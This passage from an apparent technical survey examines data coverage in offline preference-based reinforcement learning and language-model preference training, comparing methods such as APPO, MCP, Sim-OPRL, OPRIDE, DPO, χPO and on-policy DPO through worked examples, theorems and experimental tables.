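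Pessimism can also be adapted to general preferences. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) scores each policy by its chance of winning against its strongest rival, under the least favourable preference model that still fits the data. The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the target policy paired with each possible rival. The paper concludes that the coefficient for this coverage, which is larger when coverage is worse, is probably enormous in realistic settings, and that a learner is therefore unlikely to find the optimal policy from a fixed dataset.

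## Practical algorithms and experiments on control tasks

FREEHAND's planning step is too hard to compute with neural networks, so practical methods replace its confidence set with penalties that work with ordinary gradient-based training. These methods usually learn from a small set of labelled comparisons and a much larger set of unlabelled trajectories.

Each dataset can have its own gaps. A clinic might have thousands of case notes on a drug that appears in none of the doctor's comparisons. It can predict how patients on the drug will do, but not whether she would consider the result good. Or the doctor may have favoured a few courses of a rare treatment, but the clinic has too few notes to predict how other patients would respond. If the clinic draws pairs for her to compare at random from its case notes, the two datasets differ only in size. If it selects the pairs, it can fill gaps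 in her comparisons but not in the case notes.

### APPO's game between a policy and a reward

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn FREEHAND's worst-case search into a game called APPO. One player chooses a policy. The other, the adversary, chooses a reward that makes the policy look bad compared with the recorded treatment, but pays a penalty for departing from the best-fitting reward r̂. For a policy π, the adversary picks the reward r that minimises

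V(π; r) + λ · D(r).

As before, V(π; r) is the policy's advantage over the record under r. D(r) is the average absolute gap between the reward difference that r assigns to a pair of trajectories and the one that r̂ assigns. Computing D(r) requires no labels, so APPO can use the whole pool.

Suppose a policy always gives a course that makes up 5 per cent of the pool, and each course has its own reward. If the adversary lowers that course's reward by 1, the policy's advantage falls by 0.95. The course appears on exactly one side of 9.5 per cent of pairs, so the penalty rises by 0.095λ. The change therefore benefits the adversary only if λ is below 10. For a course that makes up 1 per cent of the pool, the limit is 50. With λ at 20, the adversary doesn't change the estimated reward of the common course but lowers the rare course's reward as far as the reward class allows, so the policy learns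 to avoid the rare course.

This penalty depends on how often a course appears in the pool, not on how many labelled pairs include it. A course might make up a quarter of the pool but appear in only one labelled pair, which it won by luck. Lowering its reward would then incur too large a penalty for the adversary, so the overestimate stays and the clinic gives the course to everyone. Kang and Oh's theorem assumes that the same policy produced both datasets, which rules out this case.

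To calculate V(π; r) directly, the clinic would have to simulate new treatments. APPO avoids this by having the adversary choose long-run values f instead of rewards. Any f implies a reward for each visit, equal to the value of the present dose minus the expected value of the next visit under the current policy (DCPPO uses a similar subtraction). APPO can then calculate the policy's advantage over the record from recorded visits alone. At each visit, it subtracts the f of the dose the doctor gave from the average f of the doses the policy would give.

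The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit r̂ to the labels by maximum likelihood, and fit the transitions to the pool.
2. Start with a policy that picks doses uniformly at random.
3. Find the values f that minimise the policy's advantage plus the penalty.
4. Make doses with a high f more probable.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then treat each patient with one of the resulting policies, picked at random.

### What APPO guarantees

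The theorem requires λ to exceed C_tr, the trajectory coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. Let π_t and r_t be the policy and reward in round t, and let r* be the true reward. Compared with r̂, r_t can underrate the target policy's advantage by at most C_tr · D(r_t), which is no more than the penalty for choosing r_t. The adversary could also have chosen r*, so its actual choice must have scored at least as low. Combining these facts, and ignoring estimation error in the transitions, gives

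V(target; r̂) − V(π_t; r*) ≤ [V(target; r_t) − V(π_t; r_t)] + λ · D(r*).

Averaged over many rounds, the bracket becomes small because each update moves the policy towards doses with higher reward under r_t. When r̂ predicts reward differences accurately, D(r*) is small and V(target; r̂) stays close to V(target; r*).

The number of comparisons needed for a suboptimality of at most ε grows like C_tr² κ² H/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The number of unlabelled trajectories grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND-transition. Halving ε takes 4 times as many comparisons and 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. The algorithm needs the extra trajectories because its estimates have to be accurate for every policy it passes through, and a smaller ε requires more rounds.

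Kang and Oh say their label requirement matches FREEHAND's, but their bound contains C_tr², while FREEHAND's contains C_r², which is at most C_tr. In the ten-week coin-flip trial, C_tr² is about 1 million and C_r² is 5. Kang and Oh add that their analysis also works with a potentially much smaller coefficient based on reward errors.

APPO assumes additive rewards, a known link function, and function classes that contain the true reward, the true transitions and the long-run values of every policy under every candidate reward. Unlike FREEHAND, it also requires the user to set λ above a coverage coefficient that is unknown in practice. Kang and Oh call trajectory coverage essential, but the lower bound they cite relies on data that no memoryless policy could produce, and the data in their own setting come from a memoryless policy.

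The tested version uses neural networks and tunes λ as a hyperparameter. It also replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the next state recorded in the data, so it doesn't need a transition model. The theorem doesn't cover these changes.

### MCP: an adversary that also chooses the transitions

*Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) lets the adversary choose the transitions as well as the reward. Its method, MCP, has separate penalties for departing from the best-fitting reward and from the best-fitting transitions. MCP improves the policy by planning in the simulated environment the adversary has chosen.

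MCP's formal version computes both penalties on the labelled pairs, so it responds to gaps in the labels. In the three-course clinic, only one of the 1,001 labelled pairs included course C. Lowering C's reward by 1 adds about 0.001 to the average disagreement, so the adversary gives C a low reward unless the weight on the reward penalty is around 1,000 or more.

The number of comparisons in MCP's guarantee grows as 1/ε², and the method needs no class of long-run value functions. Wang and Zhou say that it only requires data that cover the target policy. Their bound has one coverage coefficient for the reward and one for the transitions, both specific to the target. But unlike FREEHAND-transition's guarantee, it also contains a factor M_P, which compares transition errors in the data with those on every policy the algorithm passes through. The first of these policies picks doses at random.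 If some doses never appear in the data, the adversary can choose badly wrong transitions for them without penalty, and M_P can be very large.

Knowledge about how patients' conditions change can reduce the data coverage required for the transitions. Suppose the clinic tracks ten measurements with three levels each, which gives 59,049 possible conditions. If each measurement's next value depends only on two current measurements and the dose, the data need to cover just nine combinations for each measurement and dose. Wang and Zhou prove a bound for such *factored* transitions, but the bound also contains a version of M_P.

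### Results on eight robot tasks

Both papers test their methods on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. The trajectories come from the training of agents that succeeded about half the time. A script labels randomly chosen pairs of 25-step segments. The main baseline, MR, fits an additive reward to the labels and passes it to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions absent from the data. Another run gives IQL the true reward.

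The table shows percentage success rates with 1,000 labels, averaged over five runs for APPO and three for MCP. The last row is the average over all eight tasks.

| Task | IQL with true reward | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 56 | 0.5 | 63 | 70 |
| Turn a dial | 75 | 69 | 81 | 48 |
| Sweep | 98 | 88 | 17 | 21 |
| Sweep into a hole | 79 | 26 | 18 | 34 |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
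| Mean of eight tasks | 86 | 51 | 56 | 54 |

With 500 labels, the mean success rates are 49% for MR, 54% for APPO and 49% for MCP. Wang and Zhou correctly report that MCP has the best average rank, but APPO has a higher mean success rate at both label counts. Each method fails on tasks where another does well, so the table doesn't establish that either form of pessimism is generally better than MR. On two simulated walking robots with many more joints, Wang and Zhou found that MCP got more reward than MR and APPO got less.

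MR and the run with true rewards use the same pool and the same offline algorithm, so the learned reward accounts for the whole difference between 51 and 86. APPO uses the same fitted reward as MR but succeeds 63 per cent of the time on the walled button, where MR almost never does. The labels must contain enough information to solve that task, so poor labels cannot be the only cause of the difference.

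The tested version of MCP also differs from the theoretical one. It simulates only about two steps ahead and adds a term that keeps the policy close to recorded actions. On a lever-pulling task, MCP made little progress when Wang and Zhou removed either of the adversary's penalties, so the added term alone doesn't explain its success on that task.

### Asking about simulated courses

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) study a setting where the learner cannot interact with the environment but can ask an expert for new preferences. Their method, Sim-OPRL, fits a model of the environment to the offline data, uses it to simulate trajectories, and asks the expert to compare them.

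Sim-OPRL trains several transition models and several reward models on different resamplings of the data. For each reward model, it finds a policy that does well in simulation, with a penalty wherever the transition models disagree. This pessimism about transitions avoids using queries on trajectories that the simulator can't predict well. Sim-OPRL then simulates trajectories under these policies and requests a preference label for the pair on which the reward models disagree most. It is optimistic about rewards because its queries can include any policy that could still turn out to be the best. The final policy maximises the average estimated reward minus penalties for disagreement among the transition models and among the reward models.

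OPRL, the earlier alternative, draws its questions from pairs already in the record. Pace and colleagues prove that its error has one term for the transitions and one for the reward, each with its own coverage coefficient. Sim-OPRL can generate the courses it needs to ask about, so the coefficient in the reward term disappears, but the one for the transitions remains. If ε_T is the error from the transitions alone, the number of questions needed to bring the total error below ε grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target of 20, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of questions the clinic needs to ask, and the bound gives no guarantee when ε_T is above 20.

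Pace and colleagues counted the questions needed to come within 20 points of the optimal policy on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over six runs. The middle column of the following table gives the results of asking about the recorded pairs with the most uncertain labels, and the last column gives the results of using trajectories from the real environment.

| Task | Sim-OPRL | Recorded pairs | Real environment |
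|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem (Star MDP) | 4 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 49 | 66 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 41 | 53 | 25 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 50 | 71 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 225 | 642 | 75 |

The sepsis result is the closest to clinical practice. Simulated treatment courses cut the number of preference questions by about two thirds in that experiment. Testing policies in the real environment cut it by another two thirds, because new trajectories also improve the estimate of the transitions, but a hospital couldn't do this safely.

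### Choosing which recorded pairs to label

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, also let the learner choose its questions, but the pairs have to come from the record. Their method trains several reward models and a long-run value function for each. It then picks the two trajectories for which two value functions, V₁ and V₂, disagree most about the difference:

|(V₁(τ) − V₂(τ)) − (V₁(τ′) − V₂(τ′))|.

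Suppose V₁ gives two courses 8 and 5, while V₂ gives them 4 and 6. V₁ exceeds V₂ by 4 on the first course and by −1 on the second, so the result is |4 − (−1)| = 5, and the doctor's answer will favour one of the two functions. If V₂ gave them 5 and 2 instead, the result would be 0. Both functions would then predict the same preference, so the doctor's answer would not help choose between them.

Choosing preference questions by disagreement about rewards would waste some of them on parts of the task that no good policy visits. A reward contributes to disagreement about values only if it affects what happens under a plausible policy.

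OPRIDE also addresses *over-optimisation*, in which the policy exploits errors in the learned reward. Where the value functions disagree most, it lowers the discount factor so that uncertain future rewards count for less. A future value of 10 contributes 9.9 to the present value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 7 at 0.7. Lowering the discount factor is pessimistic only if future values are positive, and the paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

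In the theorem for OPRIDE, the error from the offline data depends on a coverage coefficient, but the error from the preference labels does not. However, the theorem applies to a version that collects preferences on fresh trajectories from two chosen policies. The version that Yang and colleagues tested can only collect preferences on trajectories in the offline dataset, so the theorem doesn't show that this version works without coverage in the labelled data.

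With ten labels per task, they report an average normalised score of 65 on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 57 for the best competing method and about 30 for OPRL. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates mazes, the corresponding averages were 57, 53 and 27. These scores measure reward rather than success and come from different datasets, so they aren't comparable with the results for APPO and MCP.

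### Learning what policies do before asking for preferences

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues reverse the usual order by first using the unlabelled pool to learn a compact representation of *successor measures*, which describe how often a policy will visit each state in the future. If a treatment policy averages three future visits in remission and one in relapse, its value under any reward for those conditions is three times the reward for remission plus the reward for relapse. The learner can therefore evaluate a policy under new rewards without working out the transitions again.

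The method then uses preference data to search the learned representation, and fine-tunes afterward. The labels only have to pick out a good behaviour from those the representation already describes, which may explain why the paper reports that the method uses labels more efficiently than earlier ones. But the labels can't correct errors from the first stage. If the pool has no data on what follows a certain dose, the learned successor measures for that dose are guesses.

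### Changing one dataset at a time

The clearest test of coverage in the labels comes from OPRIDE. On seven Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the policy-learning method fixed, including the adjusted discount factor, and changed how they chose the pairs to label:

| Task | Random pairs | Pairs on which reward models disagree | OPRIDE's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 14 | 10 | 79 |
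| Sweep | 29 | 18 | 79 |
| Reach | 83 | 87 | 88 |
| Mean of seven tasks | 58 | 57 | 83 |

The choice of which pairs to label therefore matters a great deal when labels are scarce. By contrast, doubling the number of labeled random pairs from 500 to 1,000 in the APPO experiments raised the mean success of both APPO and MR by only about 2 percentage points. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare the sizes of the effects, but random pairs mostly duplicate information already in the data.

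Kang and Oh ran the opposite test, keeping the number of labels at 1,000 and varying the size of the pool. APPO's success rate changed gradually with pool size, while MR's fluctuated. They didn't measure how well each pool covered good behaviour, so the result is more about the amount of data than its coverage.

Pace and colleagues varied coverage in the Star MDP by changing the policy that generated the offline dataset from optimal to very poor, and counted the labels each method needed. As the theory predicts, both Sim-OPRL and OPRL needed more labels as coverage of the optimal policy got worse. They also needed more labels when the dataset was smaller. Better labels can thus make up for some uncertainty about transitions, but only until the transitions alone cause more error than is acceptable.

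The one exception was data containing only optimal behaviour. Its coverage ratio was perfect, but its lack of variety made the reward difficult to learn. FREEHAND's guarantee would still hold if it used this data as its reference. Sim-OPRL lacks that protection because it doesn't subtract a reference reward.

### Good scores without a meaningful reward

A method can score well without learning what people want. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that policies trained with constant or otherwise uninformative rewards do nearly as well on several standard offline tasks as policies trained with the true rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

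The cause is the same conservatism that protects against poor coverage. If every course of treatment has the same estimated reward, policies differ only in their penalty for leaving the data. The learner therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour, and it scores well if that behaviour was good. A clinic whose doctors make sensible decisions could therefore train a respectable policy even on random labels.

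Yang and colleagues checked for this effect by training the same offline algorithm with a reward of zero, with random rewards and with the true reward's sign reversed:

| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRIDE, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 33 | 41 | 44 | 45 |
| Push | 58 | 34 | 5 | 59 |
| Hammer | 38 | 46 | 23 | 50 |
| Disassemble | 9 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Push past a wall | 82 | 80 | 18 | 102 |
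| Sweep | 29 | 29 | 25 | 79 |
| Push a coffee cup | 8 | 6 | 1 | 59 |

Sweeping and pushing the cup clearly require a good reward, but soccer hardly does, since training on the reversed true reward scores only one point below OPRIDE. On the push task, training with a reward of zero scored 58, while the four rival preference methods scored between 2 and 31 with ten labels each. A badly estimated reward can be worse than none because it pulls the policy away from good data. A large lead over those rivals on this task is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned the right reward.

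Later researchers try to avoid the problem by using worse data. Yang and colleagues report that near-expert trajectories, produced by adding noise to a scripted policy, make up 5 per cent of their dataset, compared with 100 per cent in the Meta-World data of Li, Misra and colleagues. Kang and Oh, as well as Wang and Zhou, use datasets that Choi and colleagues released in 2024, on which random or constant rewards don't produce good policies. Pace and colleagues include tasks that Shin and colleagues had identified as difficult for preference learning. Of these experiments, OPRIDE's is the most informative about individual tasks, because it reports the wrong-reward scores alongside the method's own.

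### Labels from a script

Wang and Zhou mention real human feedback in their introduction, but they explain in their appendix that the Meta-World labels come from the true reward. A script marks the segment with the higher total reward as preferred if the totals differ by more than 12.5, and otherwise records a tie. Kang and Oh use the same rule.

This script satisfies the assumption that every judgement is based on a single additive reward. Its labels are never cyclic, don't depend on regret and don't vary between annotators. They are also more consistent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, since that model allows occasional mistakes however large the difference in reward. A method may therefore need many more labels from a doctor than from this script.

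Wang and Zhou tested MCP on the drawer task with some labels reversed at random. Its success rate fell more slowly than MR's as the share of wrong labels grew. But random reversals affect easy and difficult comparisons equally often, whereas people make most of their mistakes on close ones. A consistent bias also would not average out with more labels.

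## Coverage when language models are trained on fixed preference data

Developers also train language models on fixed preference data. The prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the complete response is the trajectory. Each comparison pairs two responses to the same prompt. Coverage depends on how likely the trained model is to produce a response, relative to how likely the source of the data is.

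Unlike in the clinic, the learner knows the transitions when training a language model, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. It can therefore generate new responses at will. It can also calculate how likely a model is to produce a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But a fixed dataset doesn't show what people would think of the new responses.

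### DPO and the KL penalty

Training usually starts from a *reference model* π_ref, which has already learned to imitate good responses. The standard method fits a reward to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), the same form as Kallus's target policy.

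DPO does not train a separate reward model, because every policy already implies a reward, β ln(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. It searches for the policy whose implied rewards make the preference labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. This requires only the recorded responses, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that lowering the DPO loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise the expected reward.

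### Why the KL penalty controls coverage weakly

Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in a million times, and training raises its probability to 0.1. Its ratio is now 100,000, but the KL divergence is only

0.1 × ln 100,000 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ 1.06.

The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself, not its logarithm, and subtracts 1. Here it is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1, or about 10,000. If the reference probability were one in ten million, the KL divergence would rise by only 0.23, while the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 100,000.

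*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version of this calculation. If the KL divergence is K, a response with probability p can have a ratio of about exp(K/p), which is e¹⁰⁰ when K = 1 and p = 0.01.

The difference matters when the fitted reward is wrong. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the fitted reward overrates the rare one by 1.16. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the best policy under the fitted reward raises that response's probability from one in a million to 10 per cent. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the probability rises to about seven in a million.

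### What DPO can do outside its data

Song and colleagues compare DPO with the standard method, which they call online because it draws new responses from the model during training. Both methods learn from the same fixed labels. The online method scores its new responses with the fitted reward, so it needs no further human judgements.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage. To see why, suppose there are three possible responses. The reference model produces each of the first two, which are equally good, half the time and never produces the third. DPO's loss depends only on how a policy divides its probability between the first two. A policy that assigns 5 per cent to each of them and 90 per cent to the third therefore has the same loss as the best policy, however much data there is.

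Their own construction has a stricter requirement, that DPO's implied rewards for the recorded responses be nearly correct in absolute terms, not just relative to each other. Even so, with β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 is enough to move 9.5 per cent of the probability to the third response. The KL divergence is then infinite, and so is the loss in the penalised objective.

The penalty makes the loss infinite only when the reference probability is exactly zero, and real language models give every response some probability. But a response with a tiny probability is still likely to be missing from the data. If the reference model produces the third response once in a million times, 5,000 recorded pairs have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

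All-policy coverage is also unattainable for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible responses of 53 tokens, the maximum length in Song and colleagues' summarisation test. The coverage coefficient for all policies is at least that large.

The online method needs coverage only of policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute value that the fitted reward can take. This condition is weaker, but the coefficient can still be huge, since a modest KL divergence allows large probability ratios. The proof also requires the fitted reward to be bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the online method could fail in the same way if the reward for an unseen response were unbounded.

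Their remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates the penalty from the model's own responses. These responses need no labels. They tested it on summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit, using two sizes of the language model Pythia and three runs for each result:

| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
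| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is clear, but the gain in win rate for the smaller model is less certain because the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, while the model both started from scored 8.10.

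### The chi-squared correction

When a model gets worse as it optimises a fitted reward, the cause could be missing information or an algorithm that uses the available information badly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the algorithm is at least partly responsible. It proposes χPO, which changes one line of DPO by replacing ln z in the implied reward with z + ln z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref.

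With this change, a large probability ratio requires a very large reward difference. When β = 0.1, giving the one-in-a-million response a 10 per cent probability requires a reward only 1.16 higher than that of the other responses under DPO, but about 10,000 higher under χPO, which is outside any reasonable reward range. The change amounts to a combined KL and chi-squared penalty, which provides pessimism without a confidence set.

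χPO's guarantee requires single-policy coverage. For any target policy, the number of comparisons needed grows with the target's average ratio, which is its chi-squared divergence plus 1. The paper also examines a popular alternative that adds a term to DPO for imitating reference responses. This alternative has no such guarantee in general, because the existing proofs require a convex policy class, which large language models don't satisfy.

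The average ratio is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so the KL figures from HyPO's experiment suggest how large the ratio can be in practice. This lower bound is e⁴⁴·⁹, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, for the smaller DPO model and about 6 × 10¹¹ for the smaller HyPO model. If a good target is that far from the reference model, a guarantee in terms of the average ratio is of little use, even though it concerns only one policy.

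Learning could still succeed if what people like about recorded responses also predicts what they would like about others. The relevant measure is then a reward-class coefficient such as C_r. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). The reference model produces each with probability 1/3, but the dataset compares only the first two. If people prefer the second to the first with probability 2/3, DPO with β = 1 learns probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Both recorded responses become less likely and the third becomes more likely, which is correct if people's rewards are linear in the features.

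### The shape of the loss

DPO often lowers the probability of both recorded responses, which can reduce the loss without improving the model. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ and the rejected one's from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁷⁰. With β = 0.1, the probability that DPO assigns to the recorded preference rises from 0.5 to 0.999. The loss is then close to zero, even though the model is much less likely than before to give the preferred response.

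Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse this problem for a family of methods that includes DPO and IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss. Earlier work showed that these methods can't in general find the Nash equilibrium of a game between policies. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark, the policy π* that gives the lowest expected loss on every possible pair of responses. For DPO with Bradley-Terry labels, this policy maximises expected true reward minus a KL penalty.

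Their theorem bounds how far a learned policy π is from the benchmark:

KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) · Cε/c.

Here ε is how far the policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum. C is a coverage coefficient for the benchmark policy, based on errors in log-probabilities. R bounds the difference between two responses' log-ratios, and c measures the curvature of the loss. When the curvature is small, a policy can achieve almost the lowest loss and still be far from the best policy.

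The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the logistic loss's curvature shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. The same flattening makes FREEHAND's κ large. However, the squared loss matches a linear link function, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

The theorem applies to DPO and requires coverage only of π*. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' result because it also assumes that every policy in the class, and the reference model, give every response a probability of at least e^(−R/4). This assumption rules out the zero probability in their proof. It also limits every ratio to e^(R/4), so the reference model covers all policies to some degree, and the factor e^R in the bound reflects how poor that coverage may be. If the assumption applies to all 10²⁴⁹ possible summaries, R must be at least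 2,290 and the bound is too large to be useful.

Their experiment used the same summarisation task and a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, first fine-tuned on human summaries. They trained it with each loss, with and without dividing by the reference model's probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, another language model, compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. Both logistic-loss versions peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. The squared-loss versions improved at a similar rate and stayed good. With the squared loss, dividing by the reference probabilities gave a small but consistent benefit.

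| Loss, with reference probabilities | Estimated R | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |

With these values, e^R is about 6 × 10³¹ for DPO and 108 for IPO. The estimates fit the theory, but they come from the end of training, after DPO had collapsed, so they don't show that low curvature started the collapse. Stopping DPO at its peak would also have avoided most of the damage. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class that keeps the model near its starting point.

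### When a greedy learner is enough

Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee without pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. Its greedy learner returns the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward minus a KL penalty, without accounting for uncertainty.

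Their coverage coefficient concerns pairs of responses. For two policies π₁ and π₂, it is

C = max of π₁(y₁ | x) π₂(y₂ | x) / (μ₁(y₁ | x) μ₂(y₂ | x)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second recorded responses. The theorem uses the reference model for both π₁ and π₂. If the reference model gives some response 20 per cent of the time and each side of the data contains it 5 per cent of the time, C is at least 4 × 4 = 16. If the reference model produced both sides, C is 1.

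Wu and colleagues define μ₁ and μ₂ as the frequencies in the dataset. Taken literally, this definition makes C infinite for any realistic language dataset, because the dataset can contain only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. The guarantee makes sense if μ₁ and μ₂ are instead the distributions that produced the data.

With η = 1/β and true rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons that the theorem requires for Bradley-Terry preferences is

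6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N/δ) / ε,

where N is the number of candidate rewards. FREEHAND's requirement grows like 1/ε², so this one grows much more slowly as ε shrinks. The reason is that the KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the reward. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and η = 1. If the learner misjudges the difference in reward by 0.1, it loses about 0.00125 in the penalised objective. If it misjudges the difference by 0.05, it loses about a quarter as much. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so the loss falls in proportion to the number of comparisons.

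The learner does not need pessimism because no candidate policy can move far from the reference model. Each candidate multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(ηf), for some score f between 0 and 1, and then rescales them to sum to 1. A candidate can therefore make a response at most e^η times as likely as it is under the reference model. With η = 1, the probability of the one-in-a-million response can rise to at most about 2.7 in a million, however much the learner overrates it.

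The limit on scores is essential. With η = 10, overrating that response by 1 raises its probability to about 2 per cent, but overrating it by 2 would raise it to 99.8 per cent. The data must also cover the reference model's responses. If they come from another model that never produces some of those responses, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Together these assumptions provide all-policy coverage, because data that cover the reference model also cover every policy whose ratios are at most e^η. Wu and colleagues call their requirement single-policy coverage, but the single policy is the reference model, and the factor e^η accounts for all the others.

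The same reasoning explains their result for general preferences, where *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* had shown that covering the minimax winner alone isn't enough. In Wu and colleagues' game, rivals pay a KL penalty too, so the strongest rival also stays close to the reference model. The number of comparisons again grows like 1/ε, but with a much larger factor:

| η | Factor before C · log(N/δ)/ε, Bradley-Terry | Factor for general preferences |
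|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95,000 |
| 5 | 1.8 million | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 79 billion | 2 × 10³⁹ |

With rewards between 0 and 1, η = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1, the value that worked best for DPO in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments with six possible actions, η = 1 and new data in each round. Greedy learning did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore, but these experiments don't test the offline guarantee because the data wasn't fixed.

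The theorem's guarantee also applies to the penalised objective. Suppose the one-in-a-million response is excellent, and a target policy gives it 10 per cent of the time. The best penalised policy can fall short of the target's reward by up to the target's KL divergence divided by η. Keeping this shortfall below 0.05 requires η to be about 21, which makes e^(2η) more than 10¹⁸. χPO's guarantee for the same target depends on an average ratio of about 10,000. Greedy learning is therefore a good choice when a policy close to the reference model is good enough, while pessimism matters more when the target is far from it.

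A later result on a related problem supports this reading. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study decisions over several steps with observed rewards. Without pessimism, their upper bound on the number of trajectories needed grows like 1/ε but contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 485 million for four steps and η = 1. With pessimism, the upper bound keeps the 1/ε rate and loses the exponential factor. The method without pessimism may need less data than its bound suggests. Hao and colleagues also report that, for one-step problems with observed rewards, a pessimistic method is known to achieve the best possible rate whether the KL penalty is strong or weak.

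### How new data improves coverage

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argued that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models. One response is to keep collecting labels during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help so much. In *on-policy* DPO, the current model generates a batch of response pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO updates the model, which then generates the next batch.

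They analyse policies of the form π ∝ π_ref · exp(θ · φ), where φ is a vector of known features and θ a vector of weights. They assume that the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the target policy has the same form. A policy covers the target well if, in every direction of feature space, the features of its responses vary almost as much as those of the target's responses, or more. If the policy's weights are within distance r of the target's, the coverage coefficient is at most e^(2r), though it may be much smaller.

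A large enough first batch brings the model closer to the target. The updated model then covers the target better, so a second batch of the same size gives a more accurate update. As a simplified example, suppose the initial distance is 3, each batch has 180 comparisons, and the distance after an update is √(coverage coefficient/batch size), with the coefficient at its upper limit of e^(2r). The last column gives the distance when all the comparisons come from the starting model.

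| Labels so far | Distance with on-policy data | Distance with data from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 360 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 540 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 720 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

To reach 0.08 with data from the starting model would take about 59,000 comparisons.

Kim and colleagues state that on-policy DPO converges exponentially in the number of rounds once the batch size exceeds a threshold set by the initial coverage. According to them, it needs about C · ln(1/ε) labels in total, where C is the initial coverage coefficient, while any method that samples only from the starting model needs at least C/ε². The first formula can't hold for arbitrarily small ε. Each label is a noisy answer to a yes-or-no question, so even with perfect coverage it takes on the order of 1/ε² labels to locate the target within ε, which is why progress in the illustration stalls at 0.08. Collecting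 new data removes the factor of C from C/ε², but the number of labels must still grow as 1/ε².

The lower bound for fixed data applies to every learner, including pessimistic ones. In the hard case, the starting model nearly always gives the same response, while the target gives all responses about equally often. The dataset then contains few comparisons involving the other responses, and no algorithm can recover the missing information about how good they are. Pessimism can still stop the learner from choosing badly among them. To improve further, a partly trained model needs judgements of the responses it would now produce, which a fixed dataset can't supply.

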